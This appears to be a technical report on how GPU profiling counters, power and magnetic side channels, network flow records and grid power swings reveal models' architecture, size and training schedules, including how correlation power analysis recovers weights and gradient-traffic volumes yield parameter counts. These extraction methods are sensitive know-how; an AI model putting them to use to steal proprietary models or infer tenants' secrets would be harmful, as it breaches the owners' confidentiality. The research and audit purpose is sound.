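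NVIDIA has blocked the method that *Leaky DNN* used, at least on machines with the default settings. It restricted the counters and also replaced the interface for collecting them. According to *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026), the older interface reported values for each unit of the chip, but it stopped supporting counter collection with the Turing generation.

Access to these signals still depends on the machine's settings. *MoEcho* (2025) examines mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. On an NVIDIA A6000, NVIDIA's Nsight profiler showed how many threads each expert used, and hence how much of the work it received. The paper states that this required no administrator rights. NVIDIA restricts such profiling to administrators by default, so someone had probably lifted the restriction on the test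 machine.

Restricting counters also does not block channels that don't use them. The memory delays that Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured arise because the partitions of a GH200 share the hardware that tracks memory accesses and decides which data to move to the GPU. These delays revealed the model's identity and the lengths of its inputs and outputs. The researchers have reported the problem to NVIDIA. Their attack is evidence that isolation between tenants is incomplete, but it did not recover the model's layers, as *Leaky DNN* did.

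All these fixes protect tenants from one another, but a provider that administers its own machines can turn the counters back on and doesn't need a spy program.

### Weights are much harder to recover

An architecture without its parameters is a design for a model that someone still has to train. Researchers in this field mostly call the parameters weights, and their attempts to recover them borrow a technique from attacks on encryption, correlation power analysis. A layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products one at a time:

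*new total = weight × input + old total*

The observer supplies known inputs, guesses a weight, and calculates the running total that the guess would produce for each input. The chip's power draw depends slightly on how many bits of that total are ones, or on how many change. The observer compares the predicted power with the measured power over many runs, keeps the guess that matches best, and goes on to the next weight.

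*BarraCUDA*, a study first released in 2023, used electromagnetic measurements to recover a model's weights from an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small GPU board for devices such as robots. The researchers already knew the architecture, chose the inputs, and recorded about 15 million traces over ten days. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the recovered weights as highly accurate. But Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), who include three of the *BarraCUDA* researchers, point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that earlier attacks recovered only a few weights, usually in the first layers of small models. Nobody has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model in this way.

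Qaiss and colleagues simulated an observer with noise-free measurements. The observer could break AES, a standard encryption method, with fewer than ten traces, but needed 5,000 to make an approximate copy of a simple eight-layer image network and 20,000 for an 11-layer VGG network. For ResNet-18, 200,000 were not enough. The number of traces needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights made little difference.

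Rounding is one cause. In the 16-bit format that many models use, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so two different weights produce the same total and the same power draw. The other cause is that a network discards information from layer to layer. An image classifier reduces many different pictures to a few categories, so the values in its deeper layers vary less. The observer needs that variation to tell one guess from another.

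An observer needs far fewer traces to build a copy that performs about as well as the original than to recover the exact weights. But even a little simulated noise could multiply the number of traces needed by a hundred, and at realistic noise levels, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million traces.

Measurement is harder still on data-centre chips, because their tensor cores perform more operations at once, which makes the signal from any single operation harder to separate from noise. *Kraken* (2026) used more advanced statistics to extract weights from tensor-core code, and it includes a first look at how language-model weights leak at a distance. It would therefore be unwise to assume that such extraction will never be practical, but the work has little bearing on usage records. Correlation analysis needs a signal that depends on the values in a calculation, and Maia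 and colleagues found that even their fast magnetic trace varied with the type of operation and not the values. A usage reading averaged over a tenth of a second reveals even less about them.

### Per-kernel counters as a usage meter

An auditor may have good reason to want a model's structure. *Wave* uses its per-kernel counters to check a claim about a model's size. In the code repository published by sept-usc, the software collects the counters while the model generates two tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It then searches for a model that would fit those counters but violate the claim. If it finds one, the claim fails.

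The repository covers two kinds of claim. In the first, a cloud service has promised a model of at least a certain size, and the check is meant to catch the substitution of a smaller one. In the second, a developer has promised to stay below a maximum size. The developer might cheat by splitting large matrix multiplications into small ones that look like the work of a smaller model, so the tests include 13 cases of this. In both kinds, the false claims differ from the true size by 25%, so the tests give little evidence about whether the check would catch smaller discrepancies.

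Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* also correctly distinguishes families of inference jobs about nine times out of ten. Its profiler is too slow to run continuously, but an auditor could profile two tokens every few hours with little effect on the service.

If a usage meter kept such counters, they would reveal much of the architecture. In the simplest type of transformer, each block begins by multiplying its input by three square matrices. If *d* is the model's width and each weight takes two bytes, those matrices occupy 6 × *d*² bytes. A count of 157 million bytes loaded therefore implies a width of about 5,120. If the same pattern of kernels occurs 40 times for each token, the model has 40 blocks. A block of this type holds about 12 × *d*² weights, so the total is about 12.6 billion (12 × 5,120² × 40). Real designs vary, but other kernels in the block provide more equations for working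 out the dimensions.

The auditor only wanted to know whether the model was under a limit, but anyone who obtained the log could work out the model's width, depth and size.

### From the laboratory to the meter

Whether any of this applies to ordinary metering depends mainly on how long one operation lasts. Maia and colleagues' Titan V results cover about 597,000 samples from 5,708 steps, or about 105 samples per step. At 47,000 samples a second, the average step lasted about 2.2 milliseconds. Activation functions averaged about 0.6 milliseconds, and Maia and colleagues warn that a slower sensor would have trouble capturing such short events.

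| Record | Time between readings | Average steps per interval |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic sensor | 21 microseconds | About 0.01 |
| Profiling counters at their fastest | 100 milliseconds | About 45 |
| NVML readings | 1 second | About 450 |
| Hourly usage record | 1 hour | About 1.6 million |

The average test network had 89 steps, and a complete pass took about a fifth of a second. A reading averaged over one second would therefore cover about five passes and combine all the layers into a single number. Repeated passes help only if each reading captures an instant, because an average over several passes loses the order of the steps. A faster chip would shorten the steps, so each one-second reading would cover more of them. A larger model would lengthen the steps, but even if they were ten times as long, each reading would still cover about 45.

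A GPU's power draw changes from one operation to the next, but its built-in sensor refreshes too slowly to follow these changes. Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops*, found that the regular structure of language-model inference causes large power oscillations in cloud GPUs.

The accuracy figures from Maia, Xiao and their colleagues, *Leaky DNN*, *Wave* and the attempts to recover weights are therefore not evidence about readings at 1 Hz or slower. These studies don't prove that usage metering exposes architectures, because they rely on signals that such meters don't record. The *Energon* results are relevant to routine telemetry, but they concern recognition rather than reconstruction.

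Even a coarse record can reveal a model's overall size. An ordinary language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. If an hourly record gives the number of operations, an observer who also knows how many tokens the service handled can estimate the parameter count by dividing the operations by twice the number of tokens. This estimate doesn't show how the parameters are distributed across layers.

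Faster meters would face further obstacles, including compiler optimisation. Compilers often fuse several operations into a single kernel to reduce memory access. An activation function merged into the preceding multiplication no longer has its own segment in the signal. Maia and colleagues kept software versions constant and expected their classifier to fail on an unfamiliar framework. But optimisation doesn't necessarily remove the pattern. *DeepCache*, a 2024 attack on compiled networks running on ordinary processors, found that the optimised code produced its own regularities, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. An observer who can run the same compiler can learn these regularities.

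Batching is harder to correct for. A commercial service combines requests from many users, and the batch size changes from moment to moment, so a long operation may reflect a wide layer or just a large batch. Duration is also an imprecise guide to dimensions, because a GPU divides each kernel into blocks and processes them in waves. In an example from *KernelSight-LM*, a chip with four processing units needs three waves for nine blocks. It would also need three waves for 12 blocks, so the two kernels could take about the same time even though the larger one does a third more work.

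The largest models are harder to reconstruct because they run on many chips. Under pipeline parallelism, each chip's trace covers only some of the layers. Another common arrangement divides every matrix among several chips, so each trace shows operations at a fraction of their true size. Maia and colleagues could isolate the signal of one GPU in a machine with several, provided that the cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. Someone reconstructing a divided model would still have to collect all the traces, align them and work out how the operator had split the layers. Mohammadi and colleagues list models that run across multiple devices among the cases researchers have barely explored. A provider would have the traces from every chip, along with a record of the traffic between chips, which single-chip experiments don't produce. Chips that share a model must constantly exchange intermediate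 results, and the volume of each exchange depends on the model's dimensions.

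## Inferring job layout and model size from network records

Chips that train a model together exchange data in every training step. The provider's flow records cover those exchanges even if the tenant encrypts the contents, because a switch needs the addresses to deliver the data and can count the bytes. From these records, the provider can work out which chips belong to one job, how the tenant divided the model among them, and how long each training step takes. It can then estimate the number of parameters and the width of the layers.

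To diagnose faults, providers have built software that infers job layout from network records. One slow network link can hold up a thousand chips, since every chip has to wait for the others at each step. Tenants keep their settings private, so providers don't know which chips are supposed to communicate or how often. They use the software to infer those settings from the traffic.

### How LLMPrism rebuilds a job

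LLMPrism, a diagnostic system from 2025, needs only flow records. It first identifies jobs by grouping all chips that communicate, directly or through others, because chips that exchange data must be working on the same job. Traffic inside a server doesn't reach the network, so one job can look like several groups, but groups that occupy exactly the same servers very probably belong to the same job.

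Next, LLMPrism divides each pair's flows into training steps. Messages within a step follow a regular pattern, and the intervals between them change when a new step begins. The software looks for these changes and measures the time from one change to the next, which is the length of a training step.

LLMPrism then distinguishes pipeline parallelism from data parallelism by how much message sizes vary. In a pipeline, a batch moves through the model in small portions called micro-batches. These normally all have the same shape, so one stage sends the next a series of equal-sized messages. Under data parallelism, chips exchange gradients in bundles that differ in size because they cover different parts of the model. LLMPrism therefore labels a link as pipeline traffic if the pair's messages are all the same size, and as data-parallel traffic if they come in several sizes.

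This rule makes mistakes, for instance when the records for a pair happen to include bundles of only one size. LLMPrism corrects them by transitivity. Chips that combine gradients hold the same part of the model in different copies. If chip A combines gradients with B, and B with C, then all three hold the same part, so a link between A and C can't be a pipeline link. If the rule labeled it as one, LLMPrism changes the label.

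Finally, LLMPrism rebuilds a timeline for each chip. Gradient exchanges mark the end of a training step, pipeline messages mark the transfer of intermediate results, and the gaps between messages are mostly computation. An engineer can compare the timelines to see which chip or link delayed the rest.

The researchers tested LLMPrism on five 1,024-GPU jobs whose settings they knew. It classified every communicating pair correctly from one minute of flow data. Its accuracy was 96.00% without the transitivity correction. The error in the rebuilt timelines was below 0.3%, which would be less than a tenth of a second for a 30-second step.

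The 100% figure covers many pairs but only five jobs, and the pairs within a job are not independent because a single layout determines all of them. Five jobs are too few to show how well the method works with unusual training software. The result is still much stronger evidence about commercial training than the single-GPU experiments on recognition and reconstruction, because the five jobs were large and split across many servers.

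### A coarser record in service at Alibaba

*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Alibaba Cloud runs on a training service with more than 40,000 GPUs. The system uses each network card's throughput, averaged over one second, rather than the size of individual messages. A network card connects a server to the network, and training servers usually have one card per GPU, so a card's traffic can be treated as that of its GPU.

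The system groups cards by the timing of their network traffic. A card sends almost no traffic for most of a training step, which typically lasts about 30 seconds on Alibaba's service, and then sends a burst when the copies of the model combine their gradients. Cards that hold the same position in different copies have nearly the same pattern of bursts. The software converts each card's throughput into frequencies and groups cards with similar frequencies. The groups should be about equal in size, the size should divide the total number of cards evenly, and no group may contain two cards from the same server.

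The size of a group is the number of copies, and dividing the job's total chips by that number gives the chips per copy. In Liu and colleagues' example, a job of 512 GPUs has eight copies, so each copy occupies 64 chips. The number of chips per copy equals the number of pipeline stages times the number of chips that share each matrix (tensor parallelism). The software separates these two factors by comparing the timing of the bursts, because chips in an earlier stage show the same burst slightly before chips in a later one. The example has eight stages of eight chips each.

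Alibaba uses the layout to decide which connections to test. On a job with 2,048 network cards, testing every pair took 2,034 seconds. Testing only the connections in the inferred layout took 25 seconds, short enough to repeat about once per training step. Liu and colleagues report that the system found network failures with 98.2% precision (the share of alarms that were real) and 99.3% recall (the share of real failures it found). These figures measure fault detection, but they are indirect evidence that the layouts were mostly right, since the system would not have tested a connection it had wrongly left out. Extra connections in the layout would have little effect on either figure.

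The method can fail when a user starts a cluster only to debug a model, because the traffic may have no regular bursts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that new forms of parallelism can also cause grouping errors. They suggest letting users in these cases switch the tests off.

Liu and colleagues say they know little about tenants' models because of privacy, which is also one reason they give for not modifying the communication software inside tenants' containers. Their system recovers the layout without that knowledge or any changes to that software. They also encrypt the messages between the system's components so that one user can't forge a request and obtain information about another user's training job. They evidently think other tenants shouldn't have the inferred layout.

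### Systems that need more, or infer less

Other diagnostic systems depend on software that runs next to the tenant's code. *Holmes* (2025) finds abnormally slow training steps from records of communication operations, and Alibaba's *EROICA* (2026) profiles the functions that a training job runs on every machine. In *Seeing is believing*, Chen, Chien and colleagues (2026) object that a provider of virtual machines can't count on such access. They say that Pulse (2026) infers the type of parallelism from traffic at a data processing unit (a network card with its own processor), but still has to modify the tenant's communication library to mark where each operation starts and ends.

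Their own system, Unveil, uses only readings available to the provider outside the virtual machine, and its monitoring adds less than 2% overhead. It looks for known faults by their effect on the readings and doesn't try to recover the job's layout. Diagnosis therefore doesn't always require the inferences that LLMPrism makes, which matters to a tenant who is told that maintenance requires such inferences. But Unveil addresses hidden inefficiencies on individual machines, and it wouldn't identify which of a job's possible connections Alibaba should test.

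*FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) predicts a training job's traffic at each switch port, either from a formula or from earlier observations, and treats a departure from the prediction as a sign of a fault. If a job's layout determines its traffic this closely, the traffic must also contain a good deal of information about the layout.

Sometimes a provider can read these details directly instead of inferring them. Most training jobs on NVIDIA chips exchange data using the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library (NCCL). In version 2.30, NVIDIA added a monitoring mode that labels each measurement with the job, the server, the GPU, the number of participating chips and the message size. The library runs as part of the tenant's job, so on rented machines the tenant would normally decide whether to export these measurements, but on a managed service, where the provider supplies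 the software, the provider may decide.

Researchers have also studied what an outsider can infer from encrypted traffic in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. In *FLARE* (2025), an observer at a Wi-Fi access point uses the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets to recognise which type of neural network each device is training. *FLINT* (2026) has the same aim but uses physical-layer signals from 5G mobile networks, where the observer can't see individual packets. Few outsiders could watch a data centre's internal network in this way.

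### From gradient traffic to parameter count

LLMPrism's tests covered layout and timing but not model size. The size estimates here are derived from how chips exchange gradients, and they assume the observer has already worked out the layout.

Data-parallel chips have to add up their gradients and give every chip the total, an operation called all-reduce. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) sets out the steps of the common ring version. The chips form a ring, and each divides its gradients into as many segments as there are chips, *k*. In each of the first *k* − 1 rounds, every chip sends one segment to its neighbour, which adds its own values. In another *k* − 1 rounds, the chips pass the finished sums around. Each chip therefore sends 2(*k* − 1) segments, each containing 1/*k* of the gradients:

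*bytes sent per chip = 2 × (k − 1) ÷ k × parameters × bytes per gradient*

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the same factor, 2(*k* − 1)/*k*, in the documentation for its own accelerators. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 2-byte gradients and 64 copies, each on one chip, the gradients occupy 14 GB and each chip sends about 27.6 GB per step. An observer who measures 27.6 GB can work backward to 7 billion parameters.

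The number of copies has little effect once it is large, because the factor is 1.75 for eight copies, 1.97 for 64 and always below 2. The number of bytes per gradient matters far more. If the tenant uses 4-byte gradients and the observer assumes 2-byte gradients, the estimated model size is twice the true size.

Published traffic figures match the formula, though they were probably calculated with a similar formula rather than measured at a switch. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026), a paper on moving jobs within a cluster to avoid congestion, lists the traffic from one training step on 128 GPUs. For Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, four copies produce 840 GB of data-parallel traffic in total. Summed over all the chips, the formula becomes 2(*k* − 1) times the size of the whole model's gradients, or six times for four copies. Dividing 840 GB by six gives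 140 GB, which is 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. The same calculation on the paper's 2.1 TB for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, gives the published 175 billion parameters. The match shows that networking researchers use the same arithmetic, but not how large the errors would be on a real tenant's job.

The example also shows why an observer has to work out the job's layout before estimating the model's size. Each copy of Llama 3 70B is split across 32 of the 128 chips, so each chip holds about a thirty-second of the model and sends only 6.6 GB of gradients. An observer who assumed each chip held a complete copy would estimate 2.2 billion parameters.

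Even without message sizes, a job's layout sets a rough upper limit on the model's size. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives the example of eight pipeline stages with four tensor-parallel chips each, or at least 32 GPUs per copy of the model. With 80 GB of memory each, 32 GPUs have 2,560 GB. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the parameters, gradients and optimizer state, so the model can have at most about 160 billion parameters. The limit is higher if the copies split the optimizer state among themselves or move some of it to the servers' main memory.

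### From pipeline messages to layer width

A pipeline message contains the intermediate results for one micro-batch. For a language model, that is one list of numbers for every token, and the length of the list is the width of the model's layers:

*message size = micro-batch × sequence length × layer width × bytes per value*

Micro-batch size is the number of sequences, and sequence length is the number of tokens in each. With one sequence of 8,192 tokens, a width of 8,192 and 2-byte values, the message is about 134 MB.

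Working backward is harder here than with gradients, because the observer knows only the product of width and sequence length. A message of 134 MB also fits a width of 4,096 with sequences of 16,384 tokens, or a width of 16,384 with sequences of 4,096. The parameter count helps to choose between them. Each block has about 12 times the square of the width in parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model would have roughly 350 blocks at a width of 4,096, 87 at 8,192 and 22 at 16,384. Designers rarely build models that deep and narrow or that shallow and wide, so 8,192 is the most plausible width. Llama 3 70B has that width and 80 blocks.

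Comparing two jobs requires fewer assumptions. Zabreyko and colleagues list 48 GB of pipeline traffic per step for Llama 3 70B and 72 GB for GPT-3, with the same layout and batch size. If the sequence length was also the same, the models' widths should differ by a factor of 1.5, which matches their actual widths of 8,192 and 12,288. A provider that has seen a customer train one model of known width could estimate the width of the next from the same ratio, if the customer kept its other settings.

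The message may be sent in pieces. When eight chips share each matrix, some training software has each chip send an eighth of the intermediate results, then reassembles the pieces inside the receiving server. The observer would then record eight flows with 16.8 MB messages and would have to know that they belong together.

### What distorts the estimates

Many developers don't keep a full set of parameters in every data-parallel copy. Under fully sharded data parallelism, each of *k* chips stores a fraction of the parameters and collects the rest from the others as needed. By AWS's factors, a chip sends (*k* − 1)/*k* times the size of the parameters in each collection, and the same amount when the chips sum the gradients and distribute the result among themselves. If the chips collect the parameters once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, they send one and a half times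 as much as in an ordinary all-reduce. Zabreyko and colleagues treat the two methods as producing the same volume, which is right if the chips keep the collected parameters between the two passes, though this takes more memory.

Compression has the opposite effect, making the model look smaller than it is. A developer short of network capacity can send gradients with fewer bits, or send only the largest ones. The following estimates are for the same 7-billion-parameter model with 64 copies, and the observer always assumes an ordinary ring with 2-byte gradients and one chip per copy.

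| What the tenant actually does | Sent per chip and step | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ring, 2-byte gradients | 27.6 GB | 7 billion |
| 4-byte gradients | 55.1 GB | 14 billion |
| Full sharding, parameters collected twice | 41.3 GB | 10.5 billion |
| Gradients compressed to a quarter | 6.9 GB | 1.75 billion |
| Each copy split evenly over eight chips | 3.4 GB | 0.9 billion |

An observer can detect some of these cases. Full sharding spreads traffic over the whole step, while ordinary gradient traffic comes mostly near the end, and the inferred layout shows when one copy of the model spans eight chips. Compression is harder to detect because compressed gradients for a large model may take up as many bytes as uncompressed gradients for a small one. Memory readings or an operation count from the same chips could distinguish the two.

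NCCL can switch from a ring to a tree, in which chips pass their sums toward one chip and the result travels back. *Snoopie* (2026), a program that displays traffic between GPUs, shows how the two differ on an eight-GPU server. In the ring, all the GPUs had almost equal volumes. Within the server, the tree was a chain, and the GPUs at its two ends had smaller volumes than the rest. In a simple chain, an end chip sends the gradients once and a middle chip sends them twice, so an observer who assumed a ring and looked only at an end chip would estimate about half the true model size. An observer who compared the chips could tell from the uneven volumes that they weren't using a ring.

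Mixture-of-experts models cause a more serious problem. Their chips also send tokens to whichever experts the model selects, and *Leaf-centric Logical Topology Design for OCS-based GPU Clusters* (2026) notes that this traffic is less regular than that of data or pipeline parallelism. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026), a simulation study of inference, finds that the overhead of exchanges between experts depends on expert selection, expert placement on the machines and the communication software. Message sizes that change with the data could cause LLMPrism's rule about variety to misclassify a link between experts as a data-parallel link.

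The gradient estimate can fail altogether for such models because chips combine gradients only for parameters that exist in more than one copy. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters in its shared layers and 90 billion in its experts, and each expert exists on only one chip. The volume of gradient traffic would then reflect only the 10 billion shared parameters. If there are several copies of each expert, their gradients do appear, but usually in smaller rings with a different *k*, which the observer has to identify and add up separately.

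Much of a job's traffic never reaches the network. Tensor parallelism needs so much communication that developers usually keep it within one server. In Zabreyko and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 70B, it accounts for 35.8 TB per step, over 40 times the data-parallel traffic. The gradient estimate doesn't need this traffic, as long as the model's copies are on different servers. If several copies share a server, some links of the ring are internal, but every link carries the same volume, so the observer can still use the traffic that leaves the server. A job that fits within one server sends nothing to other machines during its training steps, so the provider would have to read the NVLink counters on the chips, which don't separate one exchange from another.

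The quality of the network record also limits what can be inferred. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster used by a single organisation to develop language models, where switches reported total bytes for a whole section of the network every 60 seconds. Those totals could not be assigned to individual jobs, and during one large job, a second job on six servers in the same section inflated the readings. The 60-second interval also smoothed out the bursts within each training step.

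Averaging distorts a size estimate less than a timeline. At 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for a modern network card, 27.6 GB takes about 0.55 seconds to send. A one-minute record can't show a burst that short, but its total still includes every byte. If the record covers only one job and the observer knows from another source that the job completes two steps a minute, dividing the total by two gives the 27.6 GB. Flow records for each pair of chips provide both the volume and the step time, so they reveal much more than a switch's total.

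## Following training runs and their schedule

A provider can usually tell whether a chip is training a model from readings of power, memory and utilisation taken once a second, without network records. Over weeks, the same readings show the dates on which a run started, broke down, resumed and ended. The provider can use those dates and the number of chips to estimate how much computation the run used.

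### How training differs from inference

Changes in the readings over time distinguish training from inference better than the amount of computation does. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, including the backward pass, and inference takes about two. An observer can't use this ratio directly, because inference on three times as many tokens takes the same amount of computation as training, and a provider often doesn't know how many tokens its customer is processing.

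*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports that a GPU in a large training run draws close to its maximum rated power while it calculates and close to its idle power while it exchanges gradients. The GPU repeats this cycle at every training step. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training clusters, reports that an NVIDIA H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it moves from calculation to exchange. During inference, power and utilisation rise and fall irregularly because they depend on when requests arrive.

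Training also takes more memory than serving. A common training method uses 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 6.5 TB, or at least 81 chips with 80 GB each. Serving it at 2 bytes per parameter takes about 0.8 TB, or 11 chips, plus working memory for the requests in progress. But serving software often reserves most of a chip's memory in advance, so full memory doesn't necessarily mean that a chip is training.

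A snapshot of how hard a chip is working isn't enough to tell whether it is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari measured the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved) of 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. When a language model processes a user's prompt, its arithmetic intensity can be almost exactly the same as in training because it handles many tokens at once. When it generates the answer one token at a time, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, so the work is easier to distinguish from training.

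### A classifier for nine readings

To use the pattern over time, Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop card to NVIDIA's B200. They cut the traces of the nine NVML readings into 30-second windows and computed 166 features for each window. Some features are simple averages, while others compare a series with itself a few seconds earlier to reveal a repeating cycle.

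The method proposed for practical use has two steps. The software first uses every feature, including the absolute levels of power and memory, to classify the job as machine learning or not. If it is machine learning, a second classifier uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings to distinguish training from inference.

Their main classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not training. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. These figures cover nearly the whole collection, which includes deliberately disguised jobs. For ordinary jobs alone, accuracy was 97.6% in a demanding test in which the researchers repeatedly trained the classifier without one workload and then had it classify that workload. Gargiulo and Kulp reached a similar 97% with a probe on a power cable.

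A false-positive rate of 3.06% matters more to a provider than it did in the experiment. The published rates imply that training made up slightly more than half of the test windows. If it makes up only 5% of a provider's windows, then out of 1,000 windows the classifier would flag 49 of the 50 training windows and 29 of the other 950, so 37% of its alarms would be false. The provider could remove scattered errors by waiting until the classifier gives several windows the same label, but this would not help with a job that resembles training all day.

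Otherwise, waiting longer does little for accuracy. Five-second windows gave 98.15%, so a handful of readings is nearly as good as thirty. The jobs left out of the test are a larger source of uncertainty. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server and did not test inference for many simultaneous users. A busy commercial service combines users' requests and may keep its chips occupied almost as steadily as training does, so 97.6% could be too optimistic for a provider with many such customers.

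### The "content-agnostic" claim

Customers have good reason to refuse an inspector who wants to open their files. The classifier avoids this objection because it works without opening any, using nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari describe as privacy-preserving, or "content-agnostic".

The telemetry includes power and temperature readings. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri and colleagues used these to identify published language models and hyperparameters, namely the models' numbers of layers or attention heads.

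"Content-agnostic" can mean that the monitor doesn't read the content, which is true here. It can also mean that nobody can infer anything about the content from the readings. That is a much stronger claim, and it would require every model to produce the same readings with the same probability:

*P(readings | model A) = P(readings | model B), for any two models A and B*

The *Energon* classifier did far better than chance at identifying which model was running, which would be impossible if the stronger claim were true. Rahman and Tajdari's own classifier also counts against the claim. They removed absolute levels from its second decision partly to keep it from learning the specific models in their data, a precaution that makes sense only if the levels differ from model to model.

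Chaudhuri and colleagues took seven readings a second. At one reading a second, a 120-second trace would still contain the average power and the rate of warming, so much of the signal should survive, though the accuracy at that rate is untested. An observer could not use such traces to describe a new architecture from scratch.

The claim holds in practice for weights, because the known methods of recovering them need vast numbers of measurements at a much higher sampling rate. One-second averages also reveal very little about individual training examples. For hyperparameters, the claim is true only in the narrow sense that the monitor never reads the file that lists them.

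Chaudhuri and colleagues also tried to show what an attacker could do with a leaked architecture. They trained a substitute for a translation model with the same numbers of layers and heads, and its output scored about 93 out of 100 on a measure of similarity in meaning. They also built substitutes for two of Google's image models, and pictures altered to fool the substitutes fooled the originals in 83% to 99% of cases. They report no comparison with substitutes that had the wrong architecture, so it is unclear how much the leaked architecture helped.

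The privacy claim also doesn't cover the dates of a customer's training, which the monitor exists to detect.

### A run's schedule in the records

| Event | Power and utilisation | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Rise on all chips together | Memory fills, then levels off |
| Training step | Fall and rise at regular intervals | Burst of gradient traffic |
| Checkpoint | Brief extra fall | Burst of writes to storage |
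| Failure and restart | Sudden fall, a pause, then the old rhythm | Scheduler may replace a server |
| End | Fall on all chips, with no return of the rhythm | Memory empties |
| Serving | Irregular, following demand | Smaller groups of chips work independently |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one large training run in unusual detail. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s. Most of its training batches held 16 million tokens, so each step took about 3.9 × 10^19 operations (6 × 405 billion × 16 million). At the 400 trillion operations a second that Meta reports for each chip, 16,384 chips would finish a step in about 5.9 seconds. With 8,192 chips, each running at 430 trillion operations a second, the same step would take about 11 seconds.

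A power reading averaged over one second can track cycles this long, but it would blur the sub-second steps of many small jobs. The largest runs can therefore be easier to follow, and those are probably the ones a developer most wants to keep secret.

The rhythm of training steps can also reveal changes of plan. Meta doubled the batch from 8 million to 16 million tokens after 2.87 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the way through training. On the same chips at the same speed, each step would have gone from about three seconds to about six. An observer couldn't work out the batch size, another hyperparameter, from step time alone, but a sudden doubling of step time would be a strong hint that the developer had changed it. Small drifts are weaker evidence of a change, since Meta's throughput varied by 1% to 2% over the day because midday heat slowed the chips.

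Restarts are frequent in a run of this size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day. Maintenance and other planned operations caused 47 of them, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the rest. One failed GPU can force the entire job to restart, because the chips work in sync. An observer can distinguish a restart from the end of a run because, after a restart, the same group of chips, perhaps with one server replaced, returns to the same step time.

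The frequency of failures gives a rough count of the chips in a training run. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 hours for a single H100. The expected time between failures is 50,000 hours divided by the number of chips, which gives three hours for 16,384 chips and three minutes for a million. Someone who sees a run stop every six hours might guess that it uses about 8,000 chips. This method needs no access to the machines, but it is weak because failure rates differ between chip generations and operators, and a single day provides only a few failures to count.

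Checkpoints are copies of the model's state that let a run resume after a failure. Choukse and colleagues list them among the causes of power dips, because chips may wait while the job saves its state. Developers try to shorten these pauses, so storage records may show when checkpoints happened better than power data does. At Meta, each GPU wrote between 1 MB and 4 GB per checkpoint, and these writes together briefly saturated a storage system with a peak rate of 7 TB a second.

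Idle time is harder to interpret. Chips that draw little power for a day may be waiting for a repair, for data, or for researchers to decide what to try next. The scheduler's log can narrow down the cause by showing whether the chips were still assigned to a job.

The shift from training to serving is rarely a single event. After pre-training, the long first stage on general text, Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of further training. In each round, Meta had a model write several answers to each prompt, typically 10 to 30, and trained on the best one. Writing these answers is inference. *A full accounting of models' GPU use*, a report on the Olmo 3 models, attributes 36.9% of all GPU-hours to generating synthetic data. An observer who took the first long period of inference for a product launch would date the launch too early. Sustained inference that follows users' daily habits is better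 evidence of a launch, and bills can also help to date it.

### Power swings outside the building

Ordinary data-centre jobs run independently, so a rise in one machine's power often offsets a fall in another's. This happens much less in a large training run, because its chips change state together. If 10,000 chips each fluctuate by about 500 watts independently, their total power typically fluctuates by about 50 kilowatts, because independent fluctuations grow with the square root of the number of chips. If the chips all rise and fall together, the total changes by 5 megawatts. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* shows the difference in maps of power use across a cluster, where ordinary jobs form a random pattern and a training job forms solid bands.

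An 80% drop from the 700-watt maximum across 16,384 H100s would come to about 9 megawatts from the GPUs alone. Meta reports swings of tens of megawatts when all its chips wait for a checkpoint or data exchange, or when a job starts or stops. Choukse and colleagues put the range for large jobs at tens to hundreds of megawatts. In the production trace they analysed, most of the variation had frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles lasting from a third of a second to five seconds.

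The electricity company can observe these cycles without access to the data centre. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of research on large computing loads, describes a yearlong record from Dominion, a US utility. The company's grid sensors picked up a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds, which analysts first mistook for a stability problem. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference doesn't produce similar site-wide patterns. A steady rhythm of this kind is therefore good evidence that someone is training a large model at the site.

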